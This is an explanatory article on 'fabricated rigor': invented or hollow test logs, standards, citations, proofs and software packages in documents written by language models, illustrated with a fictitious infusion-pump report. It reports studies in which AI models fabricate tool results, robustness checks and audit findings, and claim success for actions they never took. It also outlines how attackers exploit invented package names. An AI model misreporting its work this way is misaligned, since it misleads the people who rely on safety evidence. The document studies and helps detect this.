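# Detecting fabricated rigor in engineering and safety documents written by language models

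## What rigor means in a technical document and how a language model imitates it

Engineers write technical documents for people who must decide whether to rely on a machine they did not build and cannot test themselves. As evidence, these documents include artifacts such as references to standards, test logs, checksums, proofs, specifications and safety arguments. Readers usually take these artifacts as a sign that somebody did careful work. Large language models can write all of them in seconds, whether or not anyone did the work. Fabricated rigor is the appearance of careful checking in a document when nobody did the check, the check does not exist, or the check rules nothing out.

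### An example: the infusion pump report

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Delivering the drug faster than that, called over-infusion, can be fatal. Suppose a manufacturer asks a language model for a short report to support the claim that its pump "stops within 2 seconds of detecting over-infusion". The pump, the report and everything in it, including the standard, are fictitious.

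| Artifact | Entry in the report | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Cited standard | ISO 91847:2023, clause 7.4, sets a limit of 2 seconds | Experts outside the company chose the limit |
| Test log | 20 runs at 22 °C, stopping times from 1.62 to 1.91 seconds | Someone provoked over-infusion on a real pump and timed the stop |
| SHA-256 hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) | 9f2c…e41b, for the log file | The log has not changed since someone computed the hash |
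| Formal specification, with a proof | If the flow sensor reads above 120% of the set rate, the software sends a motor-off command within 2,000 milliseconds | The software meets the requirement for every input, beyond the 20 runs |
| Safety argument | The standard sets the limit, the tests and the proof show that the pump meets it, so the remaining risk is acceptable | The evidence as a whole justifies use on patients |

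### Rigor as a relation between a claim and a check

A claim in a technical document is rigorous when it is backed by a check that could have failed. A figure such as a stopping time of 1.62 seconds is not rigorous by itself. It supports a claim about a pump only if someone measured it and a slower pump would have produced a larger number.

Deborah Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) turns the idea into a minimal rule. Data that agree with a claim are no evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement and had little or no capacity to find flaws. Mayo, a philosopher, calls this "bad evidence, no test". One of the book's examples is a set of cancer trials at Duke University that over 100 patients signed up for. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins had built a model to predict how a patient would respond to chemotherapy, and they cross-validated it,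 which means testing it on data not used to build it. According to a student who raised concerns, they had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fit the model best. When researchers at another cancer center kept the model-building and test data properly apart, the predictions were no better than chance, a failure that the original cross-validation could hardly have revealed.

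Rigor also comes in degrees. According to *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. The same check can support one claim well and another poorly. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, illustrate this with a mathematics benchmark. A high score might show that a system solves textbook linear algebra accurately, but the claim that it reasons like a human expert needs much more evidence. They treat whether the evidence supports the claim as a matter of interpretative rigor, separate from methodological rigor, the correct application of methods. In the pump report, twenty timed stops at 22 °C may be a sound test of the pump at that temperature.

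### Invented and hollow artifacts

An artifact is invented if it refers to something that does not exist or did not happen, such as a standard that no organization published or a test that nobody ran. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, separates false success from fabricated detail. False success is an unsupported claim that an action succeeded, and fabricated detail is concrete content for which the model received no evidence. An invented log can contain both a false success, such as "all 20 runs passed", and a fabricated detail, such as "1.62 seconds".

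A hollow artifact exists and passes its check but does not support the claim it accompanies. Suppose the pump's flow sensor cannot read above 110% of the set rate. The specification applies only to readings above 120%, so it never applies, and any software satisfies it, including software that never stops the motor. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, would still accept a proof that the software meets the specification.

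Hollow artifacts long predate language models. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes how GS Yuasa, which supplied batteries for the Boeing 787, CT-scanned every battery for debris and wrinkles in the cells and rejected fewer than 1% of them. After two battery failures in January 2013, investigators found that the scanners could not show such defects at the resolution settings used. FlightGlobal reported that the US National Transportation Safety Board had suggested the low rejection rate might be due to inadequate inspections. The company had real records of real scans, which could mislead without anyone lying.

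Rae and Alexander use the term probative blindness for a safety activity that gives people confidence out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems. They treat an activity that nobody performed as a separate phenomenon. That distinction makes sense for accident investigators, because skipping a test is a different organizational fault from running a useless one. But the reader of a finished document sees much the same page in both cases, so here one term covers both. The difference matters again when the reader starts to check, because a search can expose an invented artifact by finding nothing, whereas a hollow artifact exists and a search will find it without revealing that it is hollow.

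### Neighboring faults and borderline cases

If a technician times the pump with a slow stopwatch, the log contains wrong numbers. This is an honest error, because the technician ran a test that the pump could have failed, and it can be fixed with an accurate stopwatch.

Hallucination, the usual word for false output from a language model, covers only some fabricated rigor. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for confident, plausible falsehoods. Olteanu and colleagues note that researchers also use it for nonsense and for content missing from the input or the training data. A wrong birthday is a hallucination by most of these definitions, but it shows no sign of having been checked. The hollow pump specification looks rigorous and may contain no false statements.

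Unlike fraud, fabricated rigor doesn't require an intent to deceive. The term therefore applies whether or not it makes sense to speak of a model's intentions, and it applies to the work of a well-meaning engineer who pastes the model's log into a safety file. Poor writing is nearly the opposite problem, since a clumsy report with a genuine log is more rigorous than an elegant report without one. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) use the phrase "polished mediocrity" for fluent, well-formatted text over thin work, and argue that such text deprives readers of a clue about effort that rough drafts used to give them.

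When the model makes up the log, the rigor is fabricated even if the pump really does stop in 1.8 seconds, because the log would have looked the same had the pump taken five seconds. The same is true if an engineer ran the test, lost the notes and asked the model to reconstruct them, because the numbers still did not come from the test.

Many documents mix genuine and invented material, so the definition has to apply to each claim separately. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes an example from its own preparation. The author, working with Anthropic's model Fable 5, noticed inconsistencies in the model's account of the experimental design and checked the source documents. The result tables were accurate, but three claims in the surrounding explanation were fabricated, with no obvious difference in tone or confidence.

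Whether an artifact counts as fabricated can also depend on the wording around it. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of integrity in AI research systems, treats a placeholder file in place of an outside model's response as fabrication if the report asserts that the call to that model took place. By the same standard, a blank pump log marked "to be completed" is unfinished rather than fabricated.

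*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a harder case. A model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote a report on two historical texts and described a "robustness check" that catalogued 30 passages in one and 14 in the other. The code it had run contained no catalogue, only 10 and 11 scores that the model itself had assigned to the texts. The model had therefore done some scoring of the texts, but it invented the independent cross-check. An automated grader gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

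### Why language models produce it

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage tends to produce good form and unreliable particulars, even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof compares writing with judging. Take all plausible texts of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Now set a quiz in which half the items are valid training texts and half are random errors, and use the model as the judge: count its verdict as "valid" whenever it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the model misjudges a share m of the quiz, the share of errors in its own writing is at least

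2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers for each correct one. The term δ compares the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold with their true frequency, and pretraining tends to make it small. When both terms are small, the bound depends mainly on m. For spelling, m is low because the patterns recur constantly. For an arbitrary fact missing from the training text, no pattern separates right from wrong, so m can approach one half, and the lower bound on errors then approaches 100%. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

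The examples are birthdays and acronyms, but the reasoning also applies to technical documents. The layout of a test log, its units and decimal places, the format of a standard's number and the tone of a safety argument recur in thousands of documents, while the stopping times of one pump on one afternoon appear once, if at all. If nobody ran a test, no correct log of it exists, and the only valid output is a statement that the test was not run.

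Later stages of training teach models to write that statement to some extent, but the way developers score models discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models from 2025, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Errors fell, but so did accuracy, which developers often use to choose between models.

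*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who bluff on written exams. Their bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". Readers of an engineering report take that kind of detail for rigor. Preference training, in which a model learns from human ratings of its answers, can also encourage bluffing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

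Researchers disagree about whether better training could remove the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The disagreement seems to come from different definitions of hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with a ground-truth function, which presumably includes answering "I don't know". The OpenAI position is more useful for technical documents, because a report can admit a gap without fabricating rigor.

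Another difficulty, which no scoring rule removes, is that the text alone can't show whether a pump stopped during a laboratory test. Feng and Liu write that language models have no internal mechanism for verifying what they generate. That is probably too strong, because *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers are right. But even a well-founded estimate that the pump stops in time does not replace testing it.

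Developers therefore connect models to tools, such as programs that run code or query instruments, and call the combination an agent. If the connection breaks, the model can still write what looks like a check without running one. *AgentAM* (2026) presents an agent for metal 3D printing. In one experiment, its developers removed the tools but kept the instruction to use them for every quantitative answer. In 80.4% of runs, the model wrote a tool call as ordinary text. In 17.5%, it also made up the result, for example a "spatter index of 1.41" with a 90% confidence interval and a goodness-of-fit measure. The remaining instruction probably encouraged this, so the figures are weak evidence of how the model behaves under a neutral prompt.

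*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) traces a similar failure partly to the software around the model. Among the faulty runs of proprietary models, 469 contained no tool call. In 462 of these, the model wrote both a request for an action and a final answer in a single output, and the surrounding program accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the action.

The requested format can also make a fabricated answer look rigorous. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), the experimenter planted absurd phrases in documents and asked a model to find them. On large batches, the model found 4 of 144 and reported others that appeared in none of the documents, such as "telepathic squirrel". It gave each invented phrase a page number and a supposed quotation, in the table layout the experimenter had requested.

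Models seem to fabricate less when the response format gives them a place to report failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) gave models tool outputs that were guaranteed to be unusable. In 14.10% of responses, the model either asserted a value that the output could not support or declined with a made-up excuse. Adding one sentence that required the model to mark the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering reduced this to 0.87%.

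### Seven questions, and how to count a detector's mistakes

Each artifact in the pump report invites its own check, and together the checks come to seven questions.

1. Does the cited thing exist? A search of the publisher's catalogue shows whether there is an ISO 91847, and a copy of clause 7.4 shows whether it sets a limit of 2 seconds.
2. Was the work done? The answer has to come from outside the report: a technician, a pump with a serial number, raw sensor data or, if an agent ran the test, its trace, the recorded sequence of tool calls and their outputs.
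3. Is the record unaltered? Anyone with the log file can recompute the hash. A match would be just as good for an invented log.
4. Is the proof valid? A proof assistant can settle this.
5. Does the specification rule anything out? An engineer can write deliberately faulty pump software and see whether the specification excludes it.
6. Does it mean what the text says? The specification concerns a command to the motor, whereas the sentence in the report concerns a pump that stops.
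7. Does the argument suffice? Someone has to judge whether 20 runs at 22 °C and a proof about software make the pump safe, and that takes knowledge of what two more seconds of a given drug can do to a patient.

The order runs roughly from what a reviewer can look up to what requires expert judgment, and the effort increases along the way. Feng and Liu argue that a reviewer must reconstruct the reasoning behind a piece of work before judging it, which can take nearly as much effort as doing the work.

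Two rates measure how well a person or program detects bad items. The true-positive rate is the share of bad items flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of good items flagged. The share of flagged items that are bad also depends on how common bad items are. Suppose the pump manufacturer holds 1,000 test logs, of which 20 are invented. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 18 of the invented logs and 49 of the 980 genuine ones, so only about a quarter of the 67 flagged logs are invented. If half of the 1,000 logs were invented, the same rates would give 475 flagged logs, 450 of them invented.

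*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), an audit of 50 survey papers, shows the effect in real data. Of the 9,012 references that İlter could check, 13 were fabricated. The first automated pass flagged 49 references as suspected fabrications, including five of the 13. Its true-positive rate was 38% (a rough figure, with so few cases) and its false-positive rate was about 0.5%, but only about one flag in ten was correct. An earlier version of the audit had flagged 17.0% of the citations it extracted, mostly because of errors in the audit software. İlter later traced most of the flagged citations to the papers' own source files, and none of those was a fabrication.

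## References, standards and software packages that do not exist

The pump report cites clause 7.4 of ISO 91847:2023 for its 2-second limit, but ISO never published that standard. Even if the standard existed, the citation could be wrong in other ways.

| Failure | How it would look in the pump report | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited work does not exist | ISO has no standard numbered 91847 | A search of ISO's catalogue |
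| The work exists, but its details are wrong | ISO 91847 exists, but its only edition dates from 2019 and has another title | A comparison with the catalogue entry |
| The cited clause does not exist | ISO 91847 exists, but clause 7 ends at 7.3 | A copy of the standard |
| The work does not support the claim | Clause 7.4 gives the pump 2 seconds to sound an alarm and sets no limit for stopping the motor | Someone who reads clause 7.4 and compares it with the claim |

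A cited standard or clause that does not exist is an invented artifact. A clause about alarms is hollow when cited for stopping a motor, even if it exists and contains the right number. A wrong year or title is harder to classify, since a reader can often find the work anyway.

Most of the evidence about these failures comes from scientific papers, because public databases list most of the works that papers cite.

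### How a program checks a reference

A checking program splits each reference into fields such as title, authors, year, and journal or conference. It then searches databases of published work and compares the closest record with the cited details. A person reviews whatever the program can't match.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, applied this method to 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing, in 2024 and 2025. Their software extracted 741,656 references and kept those that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. It compared each title with the titles in four databases, using the formula

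similarity = 1 − d / max(|s₁|, |s₂|).

Here |s₁| and |s₂| are the lengths of the two titles, and d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. A reference passed if its title scored at least 0.9 against some real title, so a 60-character title could differ from the real one by six characters and still pass.

This left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers. Sakai and his coauthors then followed the links, looked up the identifiers and searched the web. They counted a reference as invented if they found no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the title and the authors, matched no reliable source. They confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 papers, a tenth of those the software had flagged. Papers with more suspicious references were more likely to contain an invented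 one, apparently because a single bibliography rarely contains many parsing errors. Inventions were confirmed in 5% of the papers with one suspicious reference, 17 of the 28 papers with four, and all ten papers with nine or more.

The threshold for matching titles determines how many references people must check by hand. A loose threshold allows for typing errors, but it also accepts an invented title that differs from a real one by a short word. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, required an exact match, which left them 5 to 10 references to check by hand in an average paper. When a web search found nothing, they looked up the cited pages in the cited volume.

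Titles can mislead even when they match perfectly, because many false references attach a real title to the wrong people. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker that scores the title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 against the closest real paper and combines the scores:

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal.

The author score is the percentage of cited surnames that appear on the real paper. The checker labels a reference "verified" if its overall score is at least 80, "partial" if it is at least 60, and "likely hallucinated" if it is lower. A reference with the exact title and journal of a real article but entirely wrong authors scores 75, which is "partial". But if the program fails to extract the authors, it uses the title score as the author score, and the same reference scores 100.

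Neralla and colleagues tested the checker on 100 references that people had already confirmed were fake. It labeled 66 of them likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. The author names exposed most of the fakes, with author scores averaging 3.5 for the references labeled likely hallucinated and 60.4 for those labeled verified. Title scores averaged 62.4 across all 100. The test included no genuine references, so it did not measure how often the checker flags real ones. Results can also vary between runs because a language model does the parsing.

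### How common invented references are

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers by tracking the share whose titles match no known work. Before language models were widely used, that share reflected ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases. They treat this earlier share as a baseline and attribute the later excess to language models, without trying to decide which individual references were invented.

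The papers, mostly from 2020 to 2025, came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals. A first search matched 95.1% of the references, leaving 4.9% unmatched. Zhao and colleagues then removed entries that were probably not academic works and repaired badly parsed titles. This reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, so more than two thirds of the initial mismatches had causes other than fabrication. They searched for the remaining references in Google Scholar.

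The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess over the baseline had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts work in the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The invented references were spread across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by only 0.1 points.

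Zhao and colleagues consider the estimate conservative, and part of their method does lower it. They accepted a title if Google Scholar listed several papers that cited it, so an invented reference that other authors copied could count as real. But they also assumed that ordinary mismatches stayed at their old rate. If authors began to cite more real works that the databases lack, the excess would include those too. That probably can't explain most of the rise, because the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of machine writing (a correlation of 0.44).

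A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University instead counted individual fabricated references in 2.5 million articles from the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 18, 2026. The team verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 articles, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one team member works. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports a larger total of 125.6 million references, which is the number extracted before exclusions.

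The share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In one paper, 18 of 30 references were fake.

The two audits imply very different numbers of fabricated references. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* gives the Topaz team's rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 per 10,000 papers. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% comes to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, about 27 times as many.

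The Topaz team excluded references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and this probably explains much of the gap. An article that doesn't exist normally has no such identifier, so the team could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another article's identifier. They also estimated how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed. Their count is best read as a minimum, and the figure from Zhao and colleagues as a less certain estimate of the total.

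Smaller studies of computing conferences show the same rise. Sakai and his coauthors found invented references in 20 papers (0.28%) from 2024 and 275 papers (2.59%) from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six conferences, the share was 3.7%. Bienz and colleagues examined four conferences on high-performance computing, a field closer to engineering. They found no invented titles in the 2021 proceedings and 38 in the 2025 proceedings, in 13 of 353 papers. More than half of the listed authors were wrong in 46 references from 2025 and in none from 2021.

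GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and confirmed 100 false references in 53 of them. Neralla and colleagues used these references for their test. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists them, and some are crude. One gives a real article title but names the authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another names its author as "Firstname Lastname", and several have arXiv numbers that end in XXXX. Others combine real parts, such as a well-known paper on recommendation systems listed under a different paper's authors. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out that GPTZero used the scan to promote its new citation checker. The company therefore had a reason to find many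 cases, but it published each reference with a comment, so anyone can check them.

Bienz and colleagues expect fully invented references to disappear as models improve. They tried to make ChatGPT 5 produce one and failed, although its references still had wrong authors and invalid identifiers. But the rate of invented references in biomedical articles was still rising in early 2026. Publication delays may explain some of the rise, since an article published in January may have been written a year earlier with an older model.

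### Human error as an explanation

Human authors made citation errors long before language models existed. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* notes that reference errors are common across biomedical fields, and Bienz and colleagues often found misspelled, reversed and missing names in the proceedings they checked. So auditors could be labeling ordinary human carelessness as fabrication.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the invented references, because it already existed in 2021, when the same four conferences had no invented titles. A careless mistake also tends to leave the real work recognizable, with a misspelled name or a wrong page number, and doesn't usually produce a new article with its own authors, journal and page range. People can invent references on purpose, but *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research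 misconduct* suggests that this is rare, and its authors know of no article or news story that reports a case.

A single invented reference proves little about how it got into a document. The Topaz team could not determine what caused the fabrications they found, and they list careless use of AI, paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes. An honest author can also copy an invented reference from a trusted source. Sakai and his coauthors found a Google Scholar entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly presented at ACL 2024. The paper does not exist, but more than one real paper cites it. They also traced a wrong arXiv number that had spread to hundreds of later papers.

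Direct evidence of a model's involvement is rare. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers disclosed using it for references. In one paper whose authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammatical edits, a genuine reference had a web address with a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT.

There is therefore strong evidence that language models caused most of the rise, but an invented reference is weak evidence that a particular author used one. Someone deciding whether to rely on the pump doesn't need to know whether a model or a person invented the standard, because a limit from a nonexistent standard is worthless either way.

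### Checking tools and their false alarms

Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 bad, either because they could not find the work or its details were wrong.

| Tool | Bad references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
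| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged good references as often as bad ones, so its flags were uninformative on this set. It is designed for papers in the ACL conference page layout, which may partly explain this. The percentages are rough because the set has only three documents, but even the most cautious tool flagged more than a quarter of the good references.

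*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a larger test with 2,526 reference entries and 14 types of error. The simplest check, looking up the DOI (a permanent identifier for a published document), caught only 22% of the faulty entries and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones. More than half of the genuine entries had no DOI.

Language models did much better at finding bad entries, even without access to a database, but their false alarm rates varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 92% of the bad entries and 16% of the good ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 91% of the bad entries but also 70% of the good ones. Most models flagged too many papers published after their training data ended.

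When GPT-5.1 could run up to five database searches per entry, it flagged 97% of the bad entries, up from 84%, but also 48% of the good ones, up from 41%. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found nothing. A combined system did better: a rule-based program called bibtex-updater handled most entries and passed the uncertain ones to Sonnet 4.6. This system flagged 99% of the bad entries and under 4% of the good ones. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the test.

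Even the upper limit leaves many false alarms to check. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, 10,000 references would contain about 39 invented ones. The combined system would flag nearly all of them, along with about 370 good references. Sonnet 4.6 alone would flag about 36 invented references and 1,600 good ones.

False alarms would probably be worse on engineering documents. Nearly all the genuine entries in the test come from five machine-learning and AI conferences between 2021 and 2023, which the databases cover well, but an engineer may cite a conference paper from 1974, a thesis in Polish or a manufacturer's data sheet. Zhao and colleagues list niche venues as a weak point of their method and describe non-English journals and media outlets as a general source of false alarms. Bienz and colleagues had trouble even with recent papers from USENIX, a well-known computing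 association, because databases store them inconsistently.

Bad formatting causes further errors. All five tools that Badalova and Mayr tested depend on correctly extracted text, and extraction from PDF files often fails. Sakai and his coauthors found that GROBID, a common program for parsing references, sometimes extracted only about 10 of a paper's 50 references because it failed to follow the list onto another page. A report from such a program could show no problems because the program had skipped most of the bibliography.

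A search can also find a match for a reference that should be rejected. One of the references that Bienz and colleagues could not find in any publication led to a document on ResearchGate, where anyone can create a profile and upload papers. The document consisted of bulleted lists and empty figures, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline. A program that searches only for titles would accept this reference because a document with that title now exists.

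### Real works with wrong details or no support for the claim

Search tools help models find real works, but the models still get many of the details wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for complete reference entries. The models, which could all search the web, got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, so the models apparently relied on memory even when they could have looked the answer up. Some entries had one wrong field, such as a page number. In others the authors, title and venue were all wrong, which suggests the model had described a different paper.

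Language models produce more accurate references when they copy from the publisher's record than when they write the entries themselves. Rao and Callison-Burch had models draft entries and then correct them against the publisher's records, which a program fetched by identifier. The share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%, and the corrections introduced new errors in 0.8% of cases. Results were worse when the model called the program while still searching for the paper.

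Researchers disagree about whether a real work with wrong details counts as a hallucinated reference. GPTZero's list includes a real paper with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, would not count it, because its definition requires both false details and repeated failure to find a matching publication. When Kim and colleagues changed how they scored real works with wrong details, a different checker ranked first.

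In a safety document, a citation error matters in practice if it could change what the reader finds. A misspelled author's name in the pump report is harmless, but citing the wrong edition of a standard may not be, because committees change limits between editions.

None of these tools can recognize a hollow reference, such as the clause about alarms. Zhao and colleagues think this failure is more common than outright invention and say that reliable ways to detect it are still being developed. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) provides a small example. Its evaluation criteria cite five outside sources, and the draft contained 15 claims based on them. Before publication, an automatic check required every claim to point to a word-for-word quotation at a stated place in its source. Five claims failed, of which one contradicted its source and four went beyond the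 evidence. Fifteen claims are far too few to estimate a general error rate, but these errors occurred even though the author had read the sources and was under no deadline.

That check would also expose the hollow clause in the pump report if somebody reads the quotation. A program can confirm that the words appear in the source, but deciding whether they support the claim takes judgment. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* similarly proposes that manuscripts submitted to medical journals include a short note on how the cited sources support a few important claims. Reviewers could then check a few passages instead of a whole bibliography.

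### Invented clauses and reports nobody can look up

Anyone can check for free whether ISO lists a standard, along with its title and edition. The text of a standard is usually not public, so to check a cited clause, the reader usually has to buy the document or work for an organization that already has it.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to a programming tool, includes a table that links its advice to clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. A later check found wrong clause numbers in seven rows and in a worked example. Searching for the standard's title would not have revealed these errors, because the standard is real and its catalogue entry was correct. The same check could not determine whether the numbers cited from ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for information security, were correct, because the text was behind a paywall and only secondary summaries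 were available. The handbook lists those numbers as unverified.

No published study seems to measure how often language models invent clauses of standards. The closest comparison is law, where statutes also have numbered provisions that a model can get nearly right. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent that three models mentioned in their exam answers. When the models were given only the question, 34.7% of the mentions by OpenAI's o3 were false, compared with 14.6% for Claude 3 Opus and 11.7% for GPT-4o.

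Adding worked examples and legal texts to the prompt reduced the false mentions to 22.8% for o3 and 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, but only to 10.2% for GPT-4o. These models are old and the test covered Japanese law, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates for engineering standards. They do suggest that giving a model the text makes false citations less common but doesn't eliminate them. Japanese laws are public, whereas a model's training data may include only summaries and citations of a paywalled standard.

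Internal reports are even harder to check. Suppose the pump report cited "Test Report TR-0417, 2024", a document inside the company. No public database would contain it whether or not it existed, so a failed search wouldn't show that it was invented. Only the company's document register or a copy of the report could show whether it exists. Some technical reports are easier to trace, such as those in the public archive of US Department of Energy reports that Bienz and colleagues searched. Zhao and colleagues suspect that invented sources are more common in legal filings, clinical records and company documents than in science, because those fields have nothing like a citation index. That is plausible but unmeasured, although invented sources have already appeared in government reports.

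The most dependable check is to ask the document's author for a copy of the cited page. An author who has read the page can produce it, and the regulator or customer who asks doesn't need to buy every standard in the bibliography.

### Software packages and interfaces

Computer code contains references too, because programmers rarely write everything themselves. They install packages of code that others have published in a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A script that a model writes to analyze the pump's test log may require a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails, and the engineer finds out at once.

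Anyone with an email address can register an unused package name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can therefore ask a model many programming questions, collect the package names it invents and publish malicious code under those names. If a developer later asks a similar question, gets one of those names and installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

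Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, whose weights anyone can download. In all, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The open model DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.8%, was no longer far behind the commercial models. The best commercial model of 2024 had reached 3.6%, so commercial models had hardly improved by this measure. Stronger models have come out since, and Churilov did not test agents that can search a package registry before they answer.

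Churilov's first results were about a quarter higher, for reasons that also affect citation checkers. The early versions compared names with an old list of packages, so newly registered packages looked invented. They also counted some correct code as wrong, because a package and the module it provides can have different names. For instance, a Python programmer installs PyYAML but writes "import yaml". The revised study queried both registries directly, by two methods and in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and checked whether each package had existed when the model named it.

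All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one malicious package could reach the users of several companies' models. The attack still seems rare. Within about six months, people had registered real packages under 25 of 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may come from researchers or defenders who wanted to block an attack. Churilov also found that registries had previously removed malware published under at least 23 of the suggested names.

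A successful installation proves only that somebody registered the package name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names invented by small, locally run models already exist on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes of popular packages. Churilov counts a name as invented only if no package had it at the time, so his rates exclude such cases. A reviewer therefore has to check who published the package, when, and whether it does what the code needs.

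Models also invent parts of a real package's programming interface, the set of commands it offers to other programs. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) includes in this category functions that a library does not contain, parameters that a function does not accept and data of a type that it cannot handle. It excludes plain syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language but don't invent anything.

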